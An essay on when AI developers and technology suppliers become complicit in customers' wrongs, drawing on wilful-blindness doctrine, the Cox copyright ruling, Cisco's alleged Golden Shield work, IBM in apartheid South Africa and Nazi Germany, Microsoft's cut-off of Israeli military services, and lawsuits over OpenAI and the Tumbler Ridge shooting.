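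Some people avoid knowledge on purpose, which the law calls wilful blindness. The leading American case on it is *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying, and he missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known of the patent, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by eight votes to one. The majority held that defendants are wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

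The majority rejected a looser test that would have required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, so a developer that merely neglects to investigate would not be wilfully blind. A sales manager would be wilfully blind if he strongly suspected the ministry of hunting the sect and had its accounts taken out of the scanning system so that nobody would find proof. A developer that deletes every customer's conversations after a day to protect privacy learns just as little, but it isn't wilfully blind, because it has no particular suspicion and isn't trying to avoid confirming one.

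A company can also fail to connect what its staff know. One analyst at the developer may have read prompts about detaining believers, while a colleague in billing knows the account belongs to the ministry and a policy adviser knows the ministry persecutes the sect. American courts disagree about whether the company then knows all three facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report it. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' knowledge this way in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation.

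The Washington court has the better view of blame for knowing help. If nobody at the developer has realised that there is a persecutor, nobody there has decided to help one. But managers can be blamed for organising the company badly if they let analysts see alarming prompts without any way to find out who sent them.

### Can software know something on a company's behalf?

When a classifier flags an account and no employee reads the flag, the developer has the information only as an unread record. Under the Uniform Commercial Code in the United States, information that reaches an organisation counts as its knowledge from the time when, with due diligence, it would have reached the person handling the transaction. The rule covers commercial dealings, not complicity, but it suggests a reasonable standard for flags. A developer shouldn't escape blame because a flag with a 99.6 per cent chance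 of being right sat unread for six months, but it has a much better excuse for not reading each of a million flags that are nearly all false.

Modern general-purpose models often produce intermediate text before they reply, and that text might describe the clerk as an official looking for members of a banned sect. Even if the model then drafts the order, in law it has no knowledge of its own that a court could attribute to the developer, because, as Krook notes, software can't have a guilty mind.

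Mukherjee and Chang would still let courts use the model's behaviour as evidence. They propose treating an AI system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and tracing it back to the people whose choices shaped the system. This helps show what a developer could easily have found out. But treating every such prediction as the developer's own knowledge would go too far. A hosted model processes every conversation, so the developer would "know" nearly everything its billion users typed, and would become more culpable just by making the model better at interpreting what people mean. The developer would also have a reason to stop the model from writing anything that described a user's purpose, which would make persecutors harder to find.

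However, a developer that relies on a program to decide which customers to accept is using the program in place of an employee, and can't reasonably disown the results when they are inconvenient.

### Accounts that OpenAI had flagged

In the cases covered by the threat reports described earlier, including the Uyghur case, OpenAI learned a good deal about what some users were doing without establishing exactly whom they worked for. These users were still identified recipients, because OpenAI could tell which accounts to close without knowing who employed their owners. The reports cover only accounts that OpenAI caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

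Two mass shootings, neither involving persecution, have since put a developer's knowledge of a single user before the courts. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that people then reviewed the account and the company banned it in June 2025. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required.

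In an early lawsuit, the parents of a wounded girl alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune, 2026). O'Leary's statement supports a weaker claim, that the company knew this user had broken its rules on violence. Many people who write violent things never attack anyone, so knowing about the conversations doesn't mean knowing about a plan. But O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account to the police. The evidence in the account had not changed, but the company had lowered the confidence it required, which is partly a decision about how much danger to accept.

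After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed until her name became public. Once OpenAI had closed the first account, it could help her only through the second. To support the charge of aiding and abetting, the plaintiffs will therefore have trouble proving that OpenAI knowingly helped her after June 2025, unless someone at the company knew about the second account or avoided finding out.

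According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They could also help the plaintiffs, because a company could have collected a record of 1,800 refusals for one user and shown it to a reviewer, though the refusals don't prove that any employee saw such a record.

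No court has yet decided what OpenAI knew. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, accusing it of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting filed complaints on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government also sued that month. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canadian courts. On 3 December a judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue, so the cases will concern more than the banned account. On 7 December OpenAI also denied that it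 had any duty to warn the police.

In the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. A survivor filed another federal suit in August.

Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, sued the company on 1 June, and in September asked for an order to stop it developing its technology, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). He also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests he isn't confident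 that existing law covers them. A law that punished a company for what its product did, whatever its staff knew, would make the difference between foresight and knowledge matter much less.

If OpenAI is right about the Florida gunman, his case resembles variant A. The Tumbler Ridge case is closer to variant B, except that the developer closed the account it had found. The ministry's clerks should be easier to judge than either shooter, because a gunman may reveal very little before a single attack, while the clerks submit informers' reports and detention orders every working day that describe what they are doing.

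### From variant A to variant B

In variant A, the developer can foresee that some of its users are persecutors, but it has no particular reason to suspect the clerks' accounts. It is to blame only if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards. In variant B, the developer can stop helping the clerks without affecting honest users, so it no longer has the excuse it had in A, even though the model's answers are the same.

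The change can happen gradually. Newspaper reports that the ministry uses chatbots against the sect give the developer a reason to look for the ministry's accounts, and a flag on one of them is a reason to read its conversations. Variant B clearly begins once an employee who can act on the discovery, or get someone else to, understands what the clerks are doing. If that happens in March, the developer did not knowingly help with the February detentions, though the flags from February may show that it should have looked sooner.

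If the clerks return in April under new names, a developer that closed their old accounts won't know at first which new ones are theirs, but it will still know that this ministry uses the model against the sect. Once it has reason to think that a new account belongs to the ministry, it can no longer treat the user as one stranger among a billion.

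## Does the power to cut off a customer create responsibility?

In variant B, the developer could close the clerks' accounts in minutes but leaves them open. A critic will say that it is still helping them. The developer can answer that it has only failed to intervene, and that policing the ministry is not its job. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of social media companies in *Taamneh*, finding no duty to cut off customers.

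The disagreement matters because people usually judge harmful acts more harshly than failures to act. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to pull him out, and many legal systems punish the failure only if the person had a duty to act, as a parent does towards a child.

### Helping again or failing to stop

A hosted model writes each answer on request, so a clerk who sends forty requests on Monday gets forty texts from the developer's own system. If the developer learns that evening what the texts are for, any it produces for the clerk on Tuesday are new help, given with knowledge it lacked on Monday. A gunmaker, by contrast, does nothing more for a buyer after selling him a pistol.

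The developer may object that its employees do nothing when the system answers the customer's queries. The system would keep answering even if none of them came to work. Only closing the account takes a deliberate act, so it seems natural to call leaving it open an omission.

Suppose a pharmacist's computer posts a box of sedatives to the same house every Monday. He learns that the man who lives there uses them to keep prisoners quiet, and he leaves the order running. Each box goes out without him doing anything that day, but few people would accept that he had merely failed to cancel something. The sedatives are his stock, and the computer sends them as part of his business. If another pharmacy were posting the boxes, he would be a bystander, though he ought to call the police. Continued supply is an act because it is part of the supplier's own activity, even when the shipments are automatic.

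Calling continued service an act shows only that the company needs a justification for it, which it may well have. The same is true of the electricity company that supplies the secret police.

Calling the failure to cut off a customer an omission should lead to much the same verdict. A dog's owner has a duty to stop it from attacking a child, even if a passer-by has none, because the owner controls the dog. A developer similarly controls its service. The description mainly affects how much the developer has to sacrifice, since people are generally expected to give up more to avoid helping a wrong than to prevent one they have no part in.

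The power to stop persecution does not by itself make a developer complicit in it. If the ministry used a rival's model and the developer found a flaw that let it shut that model down, the developer could stop the detention orders. But it would not be complicit if it left the model running, because it had given the ministry no help. A company that is already helping and has the power to stop, however, cannot claim that it had no choice about continuing.

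### Cox and its 163,148 notices

American courts recently considered an internet provider's continued service to subscribers accused of pirating music. Sony and other record companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace people sharing songs illegally. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent the provider, Cox Communications, 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' internet addresses, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

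Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end with the account being closed. In those two years, it closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The judges thought the evidence showed more than a failure to prevent piracy, because Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular users, expected it to continue, and kept serving those users to avoid losing revenue. They rejected a separate claim that Cox had profited directly from the piracy, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever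 they did online.

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended customers to use its service for that purpose. Knowing about infringement and continuing the service is not enough. Copyright owners now have two ways to prove the intent:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encourages infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing company Grokster did this by promoting its software as a tool for copying music and films.
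- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and people use the internet for many lawful things. This meaning of "tailored" is narrower than the everyday one, since a service could be customized for one criminal customer and still have lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the limit to two routes. She thought earlier decisions had left room for ordinary aiding and abetting, and that a court can sometimes infer intent when someone goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain. In her view, Cox knew too little for that inference. A notice identified a household's connection but not the person using it, who could be any member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.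 Other connections served universities, hospitals or regional providers with thousands of users of their own. She also complained that the majority had left internet providers with no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew and whether or not they acted on it.

Ochoa thinks the Court should have followed her approach, and he criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of an early video recorder had no dealings with buyers after the sale and could not tell which of them would copy films unlawfully. A service provider keeps dealing with its users, so it may learn who is infringing while it is still serving them. Ochoa also points out that the Supreme Court adopted a different rule for trademarks in 1982, under which a manufacturer is responsible for the harm if it "continues to supply" someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. It is hard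 to see why continued supply should not matter for copyright too.

### How far the copyright rule carries over

*Cox* does not bind a court that is trying someone for complicity in persecution. The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the majority relied heavily on this and was reluctant to extend liability without Congress. The Rome Statute does mention accomplices, and France's highest criminal court requires only knowledge for complicity in crimes against humanity. Even within copyright law, lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) do not think the ruling gives full immunity to platforms that ignore piracy.

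American developers will probably cite *Cox* anyway. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann can imagine the case being cited in future disputes over AI systems that go wrong in ways no one designed. But the facts of *Cox* differ from variant B in ways that matter both morally and legally.

One consideration is how serious the wrong is compared with the harm of cutting off the customer. Ochoa considers the loss of internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement, since it can leave a whole family unable to work or study. Few people would think it disproportionate for a police clerk to lose a program that drafts detention orders. The court in *Lauria* likewise expected more of suppliers when the crime was serious.

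The developer in variant B also knows much more than Cox did. Cox had notices about past downloads at an address, whereas the developer has read the clerks' requests and so knows what they want the model to do next. It may not know which of three colleagues is using a shared login, but it knows what the login is used for.

A developer can also withhold its help far more precisely than an internet provider can. By the time a provider receives a notice, the infringement has already happened and there is nothing left to take down. Cox's main remedy was to disconnect everyone who used the line. A developer can refuse a single request before its model answers, or block one kind of task and leave the rest of the account working. It has less reason to keep helping because it can stop without taking much from anyone else.

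The ruling is a closer analogy for variant A. Like Cox, a developer that knows only that some members of the public will misuse its service cannot tell who is doing wrong, which is the point that most concerned Sotomayor.

### Leverage and responsible exit

Under Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to an abuse should stop its own contribution, however little leverage it has over the customer. For a company that is only linked to the abuse, the factors in the principle's commentary include its leverage, how crucial the relationship is to the company, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. If the company has too little leverage, it should try to gain some, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after credibly assessing the harm that leaving might do. The more severe the abuse,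 the sooner the company should expect to see change. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

A developer that can cut off a customer may still lack leverage, which is the ability to change the customer's conduct. The developer can stop its own model from writing detention orders, but the ministry may go on detaining people with other software. Under Principle 19, weak leverage is a reason to leave, because a company that can't change the customer's conduct has lost the main justification for staying. Companies sometimes treat it as a reason to stay, since their leaving would change nothing.

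A company still has some reason not to leave at once, because it can threaten to withdraw only while it is supplying the customer, and a customer that has already lost the service has less to gain by listening. Suspension partly solves this, because the company can offer to restore what it has withheld. A developer dealing with the ministry could block all work concerning the sect on the first day and negotiate about everything else.

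Leaving could also hurt people who have nothing to do with the persecution. If the passport office loses its translation tool, applicants may wait longer for papers, including people trying to flee the country. That is a good reason to keep the passport office's access, provided the developer can separate that access from the police's.

### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft faced this choice over its contracts with Israel's defence ministry. News reports concerned mass surveillance during the war in Gaza, and rights groups have since made much more serious accusations. In May 2025, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

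On 6 August The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian described recordings of millions of calls a day and a "customised and segregated area" within Azure, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). Intelligence sources said the military had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

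Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The firm and Microsoft examined the company's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, but did not open the ministry's files because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees on 25 September that this evidence supported elements of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

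The cut-off was partial. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* still lists software, professional services, cloud services and AI translation among what the company provides to the ministry. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch published a letter in which several human-rights groups had pressed the company about its remaining role (*Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*).

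The cutoff may also have come too late to interrupt the surveillance. Microsoft acted 50 days after the August article appeared, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the country where Microsoft held them within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

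Those weeks gave Microsoft time to check a serious accusation and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. But a customer can also use the time to move what it needs elsewhere. When the alleged abuse is severe and the supplier can easily restore the service, a temporary suspension during the investigation is usually better. Suspension would work well for a hosted language model, because a ministry has little to take from such an account and loses the developer's help immediately.

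In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human-rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the company had investigated whether its local staff were open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

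Microsoft closed the inquiry in June without changing its factual findings. It promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and a channel for anonymous concerns. Nobody had looked at the stored data, so the inquiry could not establish what the military did with it.

On 7 December 2026, a coalition alleged that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and crimes against humanity in Gaza and demanded that Microsoft end any service that might do so, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, two other groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's role in an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’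 via military permit app*.

Whether or not those accusations are true, Microsoft's decision undermines the claim that a large supplier must either serve a military customer fully or abandon it. It also shows that the power to cut off a customer is of little use to a supplier that doesn't know what the customer is doing. Microsoft could have disabled the subscriptions at any time, but it found relevant evidence in its own business records only after journalists had told it what to look for. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* notes that companies should do heightened due diligence in areas affected by conflict, which would have been a reason for Microsoft to search those records thoroughly the first time.

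### Signing the power away

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the option that Microsoft used. In 2021 they agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government under a deal called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 The Guardian reported, partly from leaked documents, that the deal bars them from restricting how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use those services. They can't suspend or withdraw access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

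Another reported term applies when a foreign court orders the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. According to The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, the companies are then to alert Israel by making a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country. An American order means 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900. Both companies have denied evading any legal obligations.

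A government can have a good reason to want such protection, because it would be foolish to run hospitals and tax offices on computers that a foreign company could switch off arbitrarily. But a contract could address that risk by requiring notice before a suspension, or by protecting only essential civilian services. A clause that keeps the service running after a proven breach goes well beyond what that risk requires.

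Even if these contracts say a company "can't" cut off a customer, its engineers can turn the machines off if they still run them. The company would then face a claim for breach of contract. Nobody would excuse a landlord for letting a tenant hold prisoners in the cellar because the lease ruled out eviction. Similarly, a supplier that discovers it is helping to persecute people has a financial reason to keep its promise to the customer, but hardly a moral one.

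A supplier should therefore be held responsible for signing the clause as well as for later failing to act. Otherwise it could escape blame by promising its worst customers that it would never cut them off. Customers already have reason to prefer suppliers that make this promise. The Decoder reports that Israel's defence ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and wants to renew with Microsoft only on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

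### When there is nothing to switch off

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer cut off anyone who uses it. The table shows what a developer can still do under each arrangement after discovering that a user is persecuting people.

| How the customer gets the model | What the developer can still stop | When it chooses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted account | A request, a type of task or the whole account | Each day it keeps serving the account |
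| Another company's product | That company's access, including its honest users | Each day, but stopping costs others more |
| Hosted, with a ban on suspension | The same as a hosted account, at the price of a breach | At signing, and again on discovery |
| Model sealed in the customer's system | Updates and technical support | At handover, and with each update |
| Downloaded weights | Future releases | At release |

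Courts have considered a similar question about file-sharing companies. Napster kept a central index of its users' songs, and in 2001 an appeals court held that it was probably liable, partly because it could search the index and bar infringers. Grokster and a competitor then distributed software that needed no central index, so they had no control over how people used it. The Supreme Court still held in 2005 that they could be liable, because they had promoted infringement. It added that failing to build filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

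A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over who uses it. It shouldn't be condemned for this if it had good reasons, though losing control is no excuse if it wanted persecutors to have the model. Members of the sect might need the weights so they can run the model on a laptop without the ministry or any company seeing what they write. But because the developer can't correct a mistake after the release, it has to consider foreseeable misuse more carefully beforehand.

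The case is harder if the developer closes the ministry's accounts in March and publishes the same model's weights in April. The developer can no longer claim to foresee misuse only by strangers, because it knows the ministry is likely to download the weights. But it can't withhold them from the ministry without withholding them from everyone. If equally good models are already freely available, the release adds little to what the ministry can do, and the benefit to others may justify it. If the model is much better than available ones at identifying believers from documents, the developer should withhold it or remove that ability before release.

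A rule that blames suppliers for harm they know about and could stop also seems to reward those that avoid knowing. American copyright law partly addresses this problem. Congress protected internet companies from liability if they adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but it did not require them to monitor everything their customers do. In an earlier case, Cox lost that protection because it had not reasonably carried out such a policy. Sotomayor worried that the 2026 ruling left companies with no need for the protection.

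The same idea suits AI developers. If people judge a developer partly by whether it made a reasonable effort to look, it gains nothing by disbanding the team that reads flagged conversations. A developer can also sometimes look without reading conversations. For example, if an interior ministry's bill grew tenfold in the month that mass arrests began, an account manager could ask why without reading any prompts.

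### Closing the accounts in variant B, leaving the contract in variant C

The developer in variant B hosts the model, has found the accounts and knows what the clerks do with them. Closing the accounts would not harm any honest user. The developer may need a day or two to make sure, and it can suspend the accounts in the meantime. After that, if the model is still drafting orders for the clerks, the developer has chosen to keep helping them.

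The decision to cut off access would be harder if the ministry's clerks reached the model through another company's office software that thousands of schools and clinics also use. The developer should then tell that company to cut off the ministry, and cut off the company itself only if it refuses.

In variant C, the developer's staff regularly answer the ministry's support requests and solve its technical problems, knowing that it is persecuting people. The developer therefore can't plausibly describe its part as an omission. It could also have refused at the start. A termination clause would show that it had kept a way out, but the clause doesn't help the sect unless the developer uses it. Agreeing to a ban on suspending service would be worse, because the developer would be promising to continue no matter how many people the ministry arrested.

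If the developer has already signed, it should block the work against the sect at once rather than wait for talks to succeed. If the ministry insists on a single system for the police and the passport office, the developer has to give up the passport work too.

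## Does adapting a product to a customer make the supplier complicit?

In variant C the developer sells the ministry the same model that its other customers get. In variant D its engineers also train a version that sorts citizens by sect. Most people would think worse of the developer in D, because it has tailored its product to one customer's purpose.

Tailoring can matter to complicity in different ways, which critics of technology companies often run together. It can be evidence that the supplier knew what the customer was doing. It can make the help more effective. And it can show that the supplier shared the customer's aim. Each of these can be present without the others:

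- **Knowledge only.** The developer's technicians set up log-ins to match the ministry's organisation chart, which includes a Bureau for the Dissolution of the Sect. The new log-ins don't help anyone find a believer, but the technicians can no longer say they had no idea what the ministry did.
- **Contribution only.** The ministry asks for a version that reads the sect's old handwriting and says, convincingly, that the national archive needs it. The police secretly use it on seized letters. The developer has helped them a great deal without knowing or wanting it.
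- **Purpose only.** Everyone at the developer already knows about the arrests. An account manager who hates the sect relabels a button on the ministry's screen with the police's insult for believers. The label gives the police no help and tells nobody anything new, but it shows whose side he is on.

A lot of tailoring, such as printing the ministry's invoices in the local language, does none of these things. A supplier can also be complicit without tailoring anything, as Tesch's firm was when it sold the SS an ordinary pesticide.

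### What Cisco allegedly built for the Golden Shield

The Falun Gong members who sued Cisco accused it of tailoring its product in ways that did all three. The suit ended without a trial, so no court tested their account.

According to the complaint, as the Ninth Circuit summarised it, Chinese officials chose Cisco in 2001 to submit a design for a national police network, part of a surveillance project called the Golden Shield. Cisco allegedly supplied a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified individual Falun Gong members. Police databases then kept a "lifetime" profile of each believer, combining family and contact details with interrogation records. Cisco allegedly put Falun Gong signatures into its regular software upgrades and trained agents of Office 610, the Communist Party body created to persecute the movement, to use the customised tools.

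The plaintiffs also said that Cisco's brochures at Beijing trade shows presented its services as useful for the party's *douzheng*, or "violent struggle", against Falun Gong, and that one of Cisco's software engineers called this a "major purpose" of the software. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court mentions an allegation that Cisco's Chinese marketing promised to "tailor the apparatus" to the party's objectives.

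If the allegations were true, the signatures would be strong evidence of knowledge, because anyone writing a signature for Falun Gong would learn that the police were looking for its followers. The signatures would also increase Cisco's contribution to the persecution, since a general filter can't find believers until someone specifies what to look for. The Ninth Circuit thought the tailoring probably met even the purpose standard, because Cisco would not have won the contracts without fitting its help to the authorities' illegal goals. That inference is fair, since a company that wins business by promising to make a persecution work has a commercial reason to want it to work. The brochures are weaker evidence, because a salesman may repeat a customer's slogans just to please the customer.

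Cisco denies the central claim. In a blog post it said it had never customised equipment to help any government censor content, track individuals' internet use or intercept their communications. It said China got the same equipment as everyone else, including the standard features that American public libraries use to block material unsuitable for children. Mark Chandler, its general counsel, told a congressional subcommittee the same. After a company slide leaked, he said he was appalled by a line in it but that the presentation merely listed the Chinese government's goals, according to eWeek's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity*.

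The two accounts can't both be right about the signatures, but some of the other evidence fits either. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that the Associated Press (AP) reviewed a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. That suggests Cisco knew of this use, but a standard filter might identify as much once its operator supplied the right search terms.

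Even if a court had accepted Cisco's defence, it would therefore have rebutted only part of the charge. Selling standard equipment is evidence against a shared purpose, but it doesn't show that Cisco was ignorant or that the equipment didn't help. The Ninth Circuit responded similarly when Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses.

### IBM's identity documents in South Africa

Judges have also disagreed about what tailoring proves. Victims of apartheid sued IBM, alleging that it had supplied computers, software and training that South Africa's government used to strip black citizens of their nationality. In the U.S. District Court's *Ntsebeza v. Daimler* (2009), which dealt with the contribution, Judge Shira Scheindlin compared the banker Rasche, whom the Nuremberg judges acquitted over his loans, with Tesch. She reasoned that money and building materials are fungible, whereas poison gas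 was the means of killing. In her view, goods designed specifically to cause such injuries are more closely connected with the crime than a loan is, and training the customer in a precise criminal use strengthens the connection.

On this basis she dismissed the claims against banks that had lent to the government. She allowed those about software designed specifically to track and denationalise black citizens, according to the law blog post *Recent Alien Tort Statute Case Cautions Against Corporations Doing Business* (2009).

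Tesch's gas doesn't quite fit Scheindlin's wording, because its makers designed it to kill lice rather than people. She considered a product's lawful uses only when asking what the supplier knew. Her distinction works better if it separates general resources from the means used to commit the wrong. A software subscription looks like a general resource when the ministry buys it, but a detention order written by the model is much closer to the means.

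The case reached a different result on appeal. By the time the Second Circuit decided *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015), only one allegation concerned relevant work that IBM itself had done in the United States. The plaintiffs said IBM had developed both the machine and the program for the identity document of Bophuthatswana, a territory South Africa had set aside for one ethnic group. The judges called such documents an essential component of racial separation. But their court required purpose, not just knowledge, and they thought the complaint showed at most that IBM knew its work might facilitate apartheid. They did not think a system for collecting "innocuous population data" plausibly showed that IBM wanted to denationalise black South Africans.

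They were right that custom work doesn't prove a supplier shares its customer's aim, since IBM may have wanted only its fee. But "innocuous" is a poor description of recording a person's ethnic group and birthplace in a register that helps a government decide who loses their citizenship, even if the same entries are harmless in many other registers. Whoever designs such a document has to know what it records and has good reason to ask why.

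The plaintiffs also relied on a passbook contract that IBM bid for and lost to another company, ICL. The judges answered that losing a bid is not a violation. A losing bid still involves tailoring, and the supplier can learn from it what the customer wants without giving the customer any help.

### Punched cards in Nazi Germany

An older dispute concerns how much IBM's tailored technology contributed to Nazi persecution. In the 1930s, IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, leased punched-card machines to the Nazi state, which used them in its censuses, including the 1939 census that asked people whether they had Jewish grandparents. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that Dehomag designed cards and procedures for each customer, and that IBM's managers in New York knew about this business and kept profiting from it. IBM replied that the Nazi authorities had taken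 control of Dehomag before and during the war.

Historians accept that the regime used the machines, but Black's critics doubt that it needed them to find its victims, because officials in many places worked from residents' registers, ordinary card files and lists that they forced Jewish organisations to supply. Punched-card systems needed a layout for each job, so the custom work is good evidence of what Dehomag's staff knew. It is weaker evidence of what the American parent company knew. It also can't show how many people the police would have missed without the cards.

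### Tailoring in the AP investigation

The AP used leaked emails, confidential documents and procurement records to trace American technology in Chinese policing. Some of what it found looks like custom work. Classified blueprints showed that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield. One blueprint included the aim "Consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had no control over any misuse of old systems today.

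In other cases the tailoring may have existed only in the advertising. Seagate described hard drives as "tailor made" for AI video systems with which Chinese police could "control key persons". Thermo Fisher's website described DNA kits as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The company told AP (2025) that the kits can't distinguish among specific ethnic groups. If that is true, the claimed tailoring gave the police no extra power, but the description still shows which customers the company hoped to attract and what it thought would appeal to them.

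Landasoft, a Shanghai firm and former IBM reseller, apparently made the most damaging adaptation. IBM had licensed Landasoft to sell its i2 analysis software to Chinese police. Landasoft then copied i2 to make its own product, which powered the system Xinjiang's authorities used to decide whom to investigate. In one week of 2017, that system flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious", and the police detained most of them. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police.

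On that account, IBM didn't tailor anything for the mass detentions, so a critic would have to ask what IBM knew when it licensed a firm to supply Chinese police. The case for blame is weaker still for Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services Landasoft signed up for in 2018. Microsoft says Landasoft used a self-service portal, and Amazon says Landasoft used its cloud very little and not for the Xinjiang software. A customer can open a self-service account without anyone at the supplier learning what the customer does.

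### Products with substantial lawful uses

Copyright law has an older protection for suppliers that don't tailor their products to customers. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used the machine to tape copyrighted programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, borrowing a patent-law rule that the seller of an ordinary article of commerce isn't liable just because some buyers use it to infringe. The recorder only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and its owners mostly recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered lawful.

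The rule protects general-purpose products because holding their makers liable would let copyright owners control machines that honest people want. It also makes sense as a guide to intent, since someone who sells a device useful only for infringement presumably means buyers to infringe, but nobody can infer that from the sale of a video recorder.

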